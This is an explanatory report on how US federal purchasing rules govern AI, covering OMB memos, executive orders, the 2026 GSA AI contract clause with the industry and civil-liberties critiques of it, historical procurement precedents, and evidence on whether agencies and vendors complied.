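# Government purchasing rules as a way to govern AI without new legislation

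## How could government purchasing set rules for AI, and who argues that it should?

When a government buys goods or services from outside suppliers, a process called procurement, the contract can set terms beyond price and delivery, such as how the supplier tests its product, whom it hires and what it discloses. The US federal government has used such terms for decades to pursue labor, environmental and security policy. Since 2024 it has also used them for artificial intelligence, first under President Biden and then, with quite different aims, under President Trump.

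Governing AI through purchasing appeals to people because Congress has passed no general law on what AI companies may build or sell, and federal agencies already buy AI from them. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) puts federal contract awards at over $760 billion a year, with $3.3 billion going to AI in fiscal year 2022. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) counts over $2 billion that year in contracts with companies whose services rely on AI. Such totals depend on what counts as AI, and the government has no common definition.

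### How a rule reaches a company

A purchasing rule passes through several documents before it binds anyone outside government. It starts with a statute or an executive order, which is a written directive from the president to the executive branch that a later president can revoke. For AI purchasing, Congress used the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 to tell the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to develop a way to align agencies' AI contracts with federal guidance, and Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave OMB much the same task. OMB responded with memos, including *M-24-18* (2024), which cites the 2022 act. These memos bind federal agencies but not companies.

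The instruction has to be written into contracts before it applies to companies. The main rulebook for federal contracts is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which agencies supplement with their own rules. Amending the FAR normally requires a formal rulemaking, which can take years. A class deviation, an approved departure from the acquisition rules for a whole class of contracts, is faster. The General Services Administration (GSA) has particular influence because it runs the government-wide contracts through which agencies buy much of their commercial AI.

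The agency then publishes a solicitation, the document that invites bids and sets out the terms. Companies bid, and the winner is bound only when it signs the contract. The contractor must pass some terms on to its subcontractors, a requirement called flowdown. This matters for AI because agencies often buy through a reseller or a systems integrator, while the developer of the model is one or two contracts further down.

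An agency can make a demand in a solicitation either a condition or an evaluation factor. A bidder who fails a condition is out, however good or cheap the product. Meeting an evaluation factor earns points that the agency weighs against price and performance, so a bidder with thin safety testing might still win on cost. Only a condition guarantees a minimum, but it may drive away competitors that an evaluation factor would keep in. Conditions may also lead suppliers to cluster just above a sharp cutoff, including some who would have done better without one, a drawback that the economists Simcoe and Toffel (2014) raise about environmental purchasing in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*.

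The mildest sanction is losing the award. After signing a contract, an agency can terminate it for default, and the government can temporarily bar a company from federal work for serious misconduct. Under the False Claims Act, a Civil War statute against fraud on the government, a company that knowingly misrepresents its compliance to get paid owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Whistleblowers can sue in the government's name and keep part of the recovery. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne agreed to pay $9 million to settle a former employee's whistleblower suit over the company's compliance with federal cybersecurity terms.

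The Act does not punish every breach. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the misrepresentation must be material to the government's decision to pay. A claim is weaker if the agency knows about the breach and keeps paying, or if the contract term is vague, since it is hard to prove that a company knowingly broke a promise to be "responsible". People harmed by a faulty system usually cannot contest the purchase itself because, as Mulligan and Bamberger note in *Procurement as Policy* (2019), the law generally reserves challenges to contracting decisions for competitors who lost the bid.

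### The argument and its premises

The case for governing AI through purchasing has four premises: the government is a large buyer; it may choose its terms, as any buyer may; companies prefer making one product to making two, so federal terms spread to other customers; and no new statute is needed.

The contract total is a misleading measure of the government's influence over AI companies. A company responds to the government's share of its own sales, and AI took less than half of one percent of the total in Schoemaker's figures. In *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (1993), President Clinton called the federal government the world's largest purchaser of computer equipment. It would be hard to say the same of AI today. A federal contract may still matter to an AI developer for other reasons, such as prestige or access to classified work, but those reasons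 need separate evidence.

The government's freedom to choose contract terms has better support. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court said the government, like a private business, can decide with whom it deals and on what terms. The government does face limits that a private business does not. Congress requires open competition for most contracts, the First Amendment limits the use of contracts to punish speech, and courts may ask whether the president had authority for a given term. Still, setting contract terms involves less procedure than issuing regulations. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts contracts from its requirement of public notice and comment, although a separate procurement statute requires notice of significant changes to the FAR. Supporters can see the lighter procedure as a way to act faster, but Mulligan and Bamberger consider it a defect.

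Purchasing rules affect AI outside government only if companies prefer to sell the same product to all their customers. In *Procurement as AI Governance*, Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021) write only that companies' responses "could" inspire wider adoption of good practice. Schoemaker goes further, arguing that companies often apply government requirements to their commercial business too. Software companies may not, because a second version can be cheap to make. Amazon and Microsoft sell separate clouds to government customers, and OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced government versions of their models in 2025. The effect probably depends on what the contract term regulates. A company can meet a rule about a model's answers by changing a setting for one customer, but a rule about testing before release affects the model that everybody uses.

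Purchasing rules also depend on agency staff to write the terms, understand vendors' replies and check the results, a premise that the argument tends to leave out. Evidence from states and cities is discouraging. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) analyzed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and report that they overwhelmingly lack provisions for transparency, fairness and accountability. City employees interviewed for *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024) described difficulties with colleagues, vendors and the public. Some city AI is never subject to purchasing rules because, according to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, it can arrive outside the conventional solicitation process.

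Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, argues that procurement is the wrong way to regulate digital technology and lacks the best tools for the job. He wants external oversight and mandatory requirements instead. In *Two roles of procurement in public sector digitalisation*, he says "regulation by contract" is popular because it is an attempt to fill a gap in legislation. This explanation fits the American case well, but whether it counts against regulation by contract depends on how long one expects the gap to last.

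### Who defends it, and for what

An article by Mulligan and Bamberger, two Berkeley law and technology scholars, largely attacks what they call the procurement mindset, though this literature often presents them as early advocates of using purchasing to govern AI. The article opens with COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. A challenge reached the state supreme court, but no court established how the software used gender, and Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that the state had ever deliberated about it. They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent records requests about six algorithmic programs in use at 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied the algorithm and details of its development.

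Mulligan and Bamberger argue that design choices like these make policy, so an agency should treat them as policymaking, with expert reasoning, a public record and room for outside participation. They propose impact assessments, systems whose built-in values staff can see and contest, and central teams of government technologists modeled on the US Digital Service and 18F. The Trump administration closed 18F in 2025 and turned the Digital Service over to its Department of Government Efficiency. Their proposals would add steps to government purchasing and make it slower.

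Ben Dor and Coglianese come closer to simply defending the use of procurement to govern AI. They start from the problem of secrecy, as in Houston, where the school district used a private firm's algorithm to score teachers and relied on the scores in firing decisions. When teachers sued, the firm claimed trade-secret protection for its method, and a federal court let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. In *The Procurement Path to AI Governance* (2022), an essay for The Regulatory Review, they propose that agencies secure limited waivers of trade secrecy before signing contracts, so that officials can check for errors and affected people can learn the algorithm's inputs and outputs. They call procurement a form of "soft law", which spreads norms without commanding the whole industry. They also say the method would be worth having even if it reformed only the public sector, which is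 much easier to defend than their claim about industry.

When governments have considered using procurement to govern AI, they have mostly had their own bodies in mind. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* describes a database of 634 soft-law programs on AI from 2001 to 2019, of which 44 mentioned procurement. Of the relevant statements, 72 percent addressed bodies within the issuing organization's own sphere, and 22 percent addressed outsiders.

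In a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues recommend four measures: a questionnaire on responsible AI for planning purchases, references to AI risk in the FAR itself, evaluation of vendors before the award, and monitoring afterward. Monitoring matters because purchasing offices concentrate their effort on the period before a contract is signed, but an AI system can change or fail long after that.

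Schoemaker, an Air Force major who wrote his paper as a fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants government contracts to make voluntary standards binding. His main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He would sort AI systems by risk, reserve costly audits for the riskier ones, and have private auditors conduct them while officials keep the final decision.

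The most far-reaching proposal came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, in a letter to President Trump on May 11, 2026, shortly after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of AI-assisted hacking. The group asked the administration to make federal contracts conditional on models passing a safety evaluation before release. The evaluation would cover cyberattack capabilities and, at a minimum, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. It would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would advise on the testing. According to *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (Godoy, 2026), the center already reviewed some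 models under voluntary agreements.

The letter goes well beyond what Ben Dor and Coglianese propose. They would have an agency set terms for the system it buys, whereas the group behind the letter would use federal contracts to influence what a developer releases to the public. A developer willing to forgo federal sales could still release its model, which may be why the group paired the contract condition with mandatory reporting under the Defense Production Act. It also urged Trump to work with Congress to put the regime into statute, because the next administration could easily reverse an order.

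The administration adopted a softer approach. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary review (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), in which participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before its first release to trusted partners (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). By August the advocacy group had published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal regulator that would set binding standards.

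### The precedents

Defenders lean on earlier cases in which purchasing is supposed to have changed an industry. Few of them got by without Congress.

| Precedent | How it began | Where a statute came in |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible technology (Section 508) | Statute | At the start: Congress made the duty enforceable in 1998, and a FAR rule followed in 2001 |
| Cloud security (FedRAMP) | OMB memo, 2011 | A general security statute in 2002; Congress wrote the program itself into law in 2022 |
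| Pentagon cybersecurity certification (CMMC) | Defense contract clauses, then a Pentagon plan in 2019 | The same 2002 statute; a specific mandate in the defense act for fiscal 2020 |
| Energy Star computers | Voluntary program, then an executive order in 1993 | The Energy Policy Act of 2005 |
| City green buildings | Local policies and ordinances | No federal statute |
| Hiring by federal contractors | Executive order, 1965 | Congress never enacted the order's affirmative-action duties on race and sex |

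The best evidence that purchasing rules spread to private customers comes from green building rules. Simcoe and Toffel studied 735 California cities between 2001 and 2008. Some required their new public buildings to meet a green standard, usually the private LEED certification, but did not apply the rule to private developers. They matched 26 of these cities with 180 others of similar size and similar environmental preferences, which they estimated from the share of registered cars that were Toyota Priuses. Private developers in the cities with a rule registered about 2.1 more LEED projects a year, an increase of roughly 30 percent. In neighboring cities without a rule, the increase was about 12 percent.

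A second test, which followed the same cities before and after adoption, found weaker evidence. The effect in the adopting cities was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the effect in neighboring cities held up. Simcoe and Toffel think the rules worked by breaking a deadlock in which developers were waiting for architects and contractors to learn the standard, while architects and contractors were waiting for demand. Purchasing rules could do the same for AI, where competent outside evaluators are scarce. But Simcoe and Toffel warn against extending their findings to markets where the government's share of purchases is small, which is largely the case for AI, or where the buyer gains little directly or the technology and standards are already mature.

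Hiring is the largest test of whether a contract term can change a whole company. Executive Order 11246 required federal contractors to make good-faith efforts to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. A firm with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 had to write a plan for each of its establishments, including those that did no federal work. Contractors employed about a quarter of the US workforce. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller 2017) used records from 1978 to 2004 to compare establishments that entered and left federal contracting at different times. Five years after the rule first applied to an establishment, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the establishment stopped being a contractor.

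Miller's explanation is that employers had invested in better ways of screening applicants and kept using them. If AI companies did the same, they might keep a testing program built for a federal contract after the contract ended. However, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022), a Census Bureau working paper, applied a similar design to the years 2000 to 2014 and found no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. Even randomized audits had no effect, which the paper interprets as a sign of weak enforcement. Miller's figures are consistent with that interpretation, since officials reviewed about 1 percent of covered establishments in 2004, a peak year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after almost sixty years.

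The evidence that federal purchasing made computers more efficient through Energy Star is weaker than the story's popularity suggests. *Specifying energy efficiency to stimulate the market* records that Clinton's order of April 21, 1993 led to a rule requiring federal purchases of microcomputers, monitors and associated printers to meet the program's efficiency standard after October 18 of that year. By July 1994, the Environmental Protection Agency could list more than 2,000 qualifying products from all major manufacturers, according to *Purchasing An Energy Star Computer*. But manufacturers had already been signing voluntary agreements with the agency, through a program that *Energy Star Computers* describes. *May 3, 1993*, from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, reproduces a press report that some 70 hardware makers were introducing efficient machines only twelve days after the order,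 too soon to have designed them in response. The order may well have sped up a change that was under way, but without a comparison group we can only guess how much.

Accessibility requirements rest on a clear statute, and vendors routinely publish reports on how their products meet the Section 508 standards. These reports show that suppliers respond to the paperwork, but they are weaker evidence of how usable the products are. GSA also reported in 2023 that agencies' own compliance was well below expectations.

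Cybersecurity is the closest precedent to AI, and Schoemaker's main one. He writes that the federal framework became a de facto standard worldwide because the government was such a large customer. His source is NIST's summary of public comments on its Cybersecurity Framework, which is weak evidence that government purchasing caused the adoption, since private companies could adopt the framework voluntarily. The contract terms themselves have a more mixed record. Under FedRAMP, outside auditors examine a cloud product, and officials decide whether agencies may use it. Schoemaker considers this a success and thinks it suits AI, because the audit covers one product rather than a whole company. But FedRAMP is also the reason large vendors maintain those separate government clouds.

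The Pentagon tried to examine whole companies, though at first it let suppliers attest to their own security. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found them missing many of the required controls, including some basic ones. The Pentagon then designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which would have made an outside assessment a condition of bidding. Suppliers objected to the burden, and after 850 public comments the department cut the number of firms needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085. Estimates put the cost of an audited certification at about $37,000 a year per company, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. But self-assessments had a poor record. In a 2022 survey of 300 defense suppliers, 70 percent claimed compliance based on their own assessment, while 13 percent met the minimum.

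The Pentagon finalized CMMC in the autumn of 2025, six years after announcing it. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, Congress has since directed the Pentagon, in section 1513 of the defense authorization act, to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and then write that framework into both CMMC and the defense supplement to the FAR.

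## What do the federal rules on buying AI require?

Congress helped shape the civilian rules too, so "without new legislation" is only partly accurate. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on how agencies buy and use AI, and required agencies to publish plans for following it. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 put into law the inventories of AI uses that agencies publish, and its instruction on contracts is the basis for M-24-18. Both statutes concern the government's own AI and don't regulate AI companies generally. They also left most of the detail to OMB, which is why the rules could change so much after 2024 without a change in the statutes.

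### The 2024 memos

In March 2024, under the Biden administration, the Office of Management and Budget issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually called M-24-10. It gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer, a senior official to coordinate its use of AI and manage the risks. Agencies also had to list their AI uses every year and publish the list. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list theirs individually, and the memo did not cover AI in national security systems.

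The stricter rules depended on how an agency used a system, not on how powerful it was, so the same language model could be covered in a benefits office but not in a mailroom. AI counted as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An appendix listed uses that OMB presumed to qualify, and a chief AI officer could rebut that presumption only with a documented risk assessment.

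Agencies had to apply a set of minimum practices to AI in either category by December 1, 2024, or stop using it until they did. An agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in conditions close to real use, and have the results reviewed by someone who had not helped develop it. After deployment, the agency had to monitor the system, train the operators, repeat the risk review at least once a year, and keep people accountable for consequential decisions. For rights-impacting AI, it also had to look for significant disparities between demographic groups, consult affected communities, and notify people when AI led to a decision against them. Where practicable, it had to offer them human review and a way to opt out.

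OMB could extend the deadline once, by up to a year. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a practice for a particular system, after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary. But the officer did not need OMB's approval, and worked for the agency that wanted to use the system.

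M-24-10 gave agencies little power over their vendors. An agency that could not see a product's code or data was supposed to test the product from outside, for instance by sending it queries and studying the answers. For products already in use, the memo suggested asking vendors to improve their testing or documentation voluntarily.

The second memo, OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18), issued on September 24, 2024, was meant to turn such requests into contract terms. Agencies had until November 1 to identify contracts involving rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI and until December 1 to bring them into compliance, which left very little time to renegotiate a software contract. The memo exempted common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text, as well as AI that a contractor happened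 to use in its own work. For all other AI contracts, it applied to solicitations issued at least 180 days later, starting March 23, 2025. The Trump administration replaced the memo eleven days after that date.

### What the 2025 memos kept and dropped

The replacements, both dated April 3, 2025, were M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Their tone was very different, with much more about removing barriers to adoption, but they kept most of the earlier requirements, including chief AI officers, inventories, minimum practices and waivers. A single category, high-impact AI, replaced the earlier two, and it still depends on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a significant decision.

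| | 2024 memos | 2025 memos |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated category | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Deadline for minimum practices | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight | Required | Required |
| Human review or appeal for affected people | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Kept |
| Testing for disparities between demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement |
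| Individual notice and opt-out | Required for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | Dropped |
| Training commercial models on agency data | Contract protections recommended | Barred for non-public data without the agency's consent |
| Vendor lock-in | Agencies must take steps to prevent it | Kept, with terms on portability and pricing |
| Origin of the AI | No general preference | Preference for American AI |

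Most of the requirements OMB dropped had protected people affected by decisions. M-25-21 still requires impact assessments to consider privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and people can still appeal decisions. But they have less reason to appeal if they never learn that AI played a part.

M-25-22 protects the government's commercial interests more firmly than its predecessor did. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data, or a system's outputs from that data, to train publicly or commercially available models unless the agency explicitly consents. Agencies must also seek terms that let them move their data and models to another supplier. They should buy American AI where they can, a preference that GSA later tried to turn into a ban on foreign AI.

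### From agencies' conduct to models' answers

Until July 2025, the rules mostly concerned how agencies chose and supervised AI. That month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which concerned the answers that models give. It set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for agencies' purchases of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. A model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral. The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

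The order was milder in practice than its title suggests. It told OMB to allow for technical limits and to let vendors comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. OMB's memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, tells agencies to put the principles into LLM contracts and collect mostly ordinary paperwork: the vendor's usage policy, a technical description of the model, guidance for users and a channel for reporting bad outputs. Large developers already publish much of this.

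Under the order, if an agency terminates a contract because the vendor violated the principles, the vendor must pay to decommission the system. The Energy Department went further with a clause that makes compliance material to payment, the test from *Escobar*. Even so, a False Claims Act case over neutrality would be hard to prove. An agency can establish whether a vendor ran a test, but two officials can read the same answer about affirmative action and disagree about whether it is neutral.

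### The GSA clause and its critics

GSA tried to put all of this into one standard clause, numbered 552.239-7001. It released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models. The law firm Venable reports in *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) that GSA allowed two weeks for comment and planned to add the clause to every new and existing contract under its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog from which agencies buy commercial products. After companies asked for more time, GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and took the clause out of that round of contract changes, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). In its notice, GSA (2026), the agency promised to consider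 comments but not to answer them formally, an example of the thin procedure that Mulligan and Bamberger object to.

The most contentious terms concerned who decides what the AI may be used for. GSA wanted an irrevocable license to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse" a request because of the company's "discretionary policies". The draft did not require a company to retrain its model or change the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), so in practice the refusal term would have applied to the filters and instructions that companies place around a model. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) likewise interprets the term as a limit on guardrails that go beyond what the law requires.

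The draft's last paragraph let an agency and a contractor agree to revise the license and the refusal term for a particular order, but not the American AI requirement or the Unbiased AI Principles.

GSA narrowed the broad license in its revised draft of June 17, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision limited the government's rights to the scope of the contract, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license and the protection for companies' intellectual property in its August comments (PSC, 2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a detailed account of the final text in the trade publication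 FedScoop, mentions neither the lawful-use license nor the ban on refusals. That suggests both stayed out, though the evidence is weaker for the ban on refusals because the law firms did not single out its removal.

The final clause still overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service, including click-through agreements, according to another Wiley alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Without the license, this provision matters less, because the clause can override a usage policy only where it gives the government a right that the policy contradicts.

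Industry also won changes to the rule on foreign AI. The March draft banned any system with components that non-US entities had developed or controlled, which would have been hard to meet because even American products often contain open-source code from abroad. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected, and in June GSA replaced the ban with a preference for American developers and a risk-based screening of foreign ownership. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still worried about open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Under the final clause, contractors need not pass the foreign-control terms down for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose code and training data are public. The exception doesn't cover open-weight models, which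 anyone can download but whose training data and code stay private. PSC had asked for relief for developers of open-weight models and for a phased timeline. GSA published the final text in late September and made it mandatory for new contracts on October 19.

Civil-liberties groups and companies wanted much the same thing on ideology. The March draft had copied the order's two principles but left out its exception for judgments that the user requests or can see. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups criticized the principles in a joint letter that summer, and GSA removed most of the language. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University who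 wrote the critique "Governance by Sledgehammer", welcomed the change. She thought it showed how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and contractually.

The removal was incomplete, because contractors must still hand over documentation tied to the principles on request, and the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told Will that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and feared officials could use it to exclude companies over content they disliked. Another change strengthens her worry. Earlier drafts let the government suspend a system until the company fixed its performance problems, but the final clause lets it suspend use "at any time".

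Several other objections led to changes. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) criticized the June draft for applying the clause wherever an LLM processed government data. The final version applies only when the government is buying the AI, and excludes tools that contractors use internally, unless a contracting officer decides otherwise. Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not on who developed the model, and GSA rewrote the flowdown rule along those lines.

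Tillipman proposed protecting records that together reveal how the government works, even if no single record does. One example might be a log showing that an agency's lawyers had begun asking a chatbot about a particular company. GSA adopted something close to her test. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, but it did not.

The least ideological part of the March draft survived best. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency 30 days with a new major version of a model before withdrawing the old one. If the contractor discovers that a change has materially weakened the model's guardrails or accuracy, it must report this within seven days. The government can also run its own tests on the system as its employees use it. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy these terms. They let an agency do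 some of the monitoring after the award that Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues recommend.

The clause is a class deviation, so it binds GSA's buyers now, and GSA can rescind it without a rulemaking. The formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

### Who would owe what: a small firm and a large model

In *GSA's New AI Clause*, the law firm Baker Botts imagines a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool sends documents to a large developer's model under a click-through agreement that the company cannot negotiate. The department might use the tool to summarize medical records for disability claims.

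The department's own duties come from M-25-21 and are the same under either version of the clause. If its staff rely on the summaries as a principal basis for granting or denying benefits, the tool is high-impact. The department must then assess, test and monitor it, train the staff, and give claimants a way to get human review. The department can ask the firm for the necessary documents but cannot transfer the responsibility to the firm.

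The March draft would have required the firm to disclose, within 30 days of the award, every AI system it used. The firm would also have had to use only American AI, keep the department's data separate from other customers' data, and report security incidents within 72 hours. It would have been responsible for the developer's compliance as well. If the developer's filter blocked a summary of a record because the record described a suicide attempt, the firm would apparently have been in breach, even though only the developer could switch the filter off. If the department terminated the contract over the Unbiased AI Principles, the firm would have owed reasonable decommissioning costs, with no cap.

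The draft imposed many duties on "the Contractor and Service Provider" together, but it defined a service provider, in this case the developer, as a company that is not a party to the contract. Because a contract does not ordinarily bind outsiders, the developer would have owed those duties only if the contractor had persuaded it to accept matching terms. If the developer had not accepted them, the government would have held the contractor responsible.

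The final clause still covers the tool, because it applies to document products in which an LLM is a material feature. The firm is still responsible for carrying out the clause, but more of its duties are now to make an effort and document it. It must use best efforts to vet the developer, keep records of the vetting, and report a material violation within 72 hours. If the developer retires the model, the firm must pass on the notice within five business days and use best efforts to get the department access to the successor. Decommissioning costs after a termination for cause cannot exceed 25 percent of the order, which is $100,000 on a $400,000 order.

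The developer now counts as a subcontractor because the department's records pass through its systems. The firm must therefore get the developer to accept the clause's terms, but as a click-through customer, the firm has no more bargaining power in October than it had in March. The Wiley alert lists attestations from subcontractors among the ways to demonstrate compliance, but this helps the firm only if the developer will sign one.

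The firm could avoid that negotiation by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own servers. The developer would then handle no government data and would seem to fall outside the definition of a subcontractor. But the firm would have to meet the data and testing terms itself, and the foreign-control requirements would still apply.

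## Have the rules changed what agencies and AI companies do?

The first real test of OMB's rules came on April 3, 2026, when agencies had to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The results ranged from reports of full compliance to no reply.

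The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported on the required practices for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. NASA claimed that its one high-impact use complied, but its own inventory showed that the agency had not finished an independent review or a monitoring plan. The State Department's inventory described no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

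Other agencies reclassified their AI as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records-management system, and the Energy Department did it for two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Some of these decisions may be right, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the agency that classifies a tool is also the one that would have to carry out the minimum practices. Reclassifying the tool removes all of those requirements at once, which may be why FedScoop found only one waiver in use.

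The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not reply. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. It runs Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and check their identity against biometric databases, the kind of use the rules are meant to cover.

The deadline led some agencies to withdraw tools and publish more about the rest, though nearly all the evidence comes from agencies' own accounts. OMB's category of high-impact AI may also be getting narrower. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, advised that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). These uses include evaluating applicants, even though OMB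 presumes that AI used for federal employment decisions is high-impact. OPM reasons that the AI is not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work.

OPM's chief information officer said the memo was for "overly cautious" agencies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that a tool's summaries and recommendations can strongly affect who gets hired even if a person decides. Much depends on how independent the review is in practice, since an official who reads only the top twenty names on an AI-ranked list hasn't reviewed the other applicants.

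The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI acquisitions in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). These involved 44 contracts and agreements at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, GSA and VA. GAO also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department. All five agencies had trouble in six areas: finding technical experts, securing rights to data and intellectual property, buying quickly enough, writing requirements and contract terms, testing, and pricing.

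Department of Veterans Affairs officials working on automated benefits decisions said they lacked the expertise to write good criteria for choosing a vendor. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency, one team used an existing contract to save time and then found it could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. Another team could not share an AI system's damage assessments with state partners because it had not obtained the data rights.

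Agencies awarded all of these contracts before OMB issued its current purchasing memo in April 2025, so the cases show the problems OMB faced but not whether the memo solved them. GAO also found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. OMB wants agencies to share those lessons through an online repository that GSA runs. Officials at all four said they weren't prepared to contribute because their own policies didn't require them to collect lessons. The agencies agreed to fix this.

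### Can buyers check what sellers tell them?

Much of the federal approach relies on documents that companies write about their own products. State and local governments have tried something similar with the AI FactSheet, a form from a group of public agencies called the GovAI Coalition. It has 23 open-ended questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on an analysis of 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two reviewers with AI expertise scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 on several topics and settled disagreements by discussion.

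Vendors were good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on that topic. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one reported no performance results, and most of those named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

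The interviews help explain why. Vendors often treated the form as marketing, understandably, since the coalition publishes the answers in a searchable registry. Some buyers didn't want technical detail. A federal agency might get better answers because it can demand documents in private and make them a condition of the contract, but it would still need someone who can tell good answers from bad ones. Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms are more useful for starting a conversation with a vendor than for judging its product.

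Some purchases go through without anyone asking questions about the tool. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. In many of these cities, staff could buy cheap tools with a government purchasing card, without competitive bidding and sometimes without telling the technology department. Other purchases "piggybacked" on a contract that another government had negotiated, and the city often added no terms of its own.

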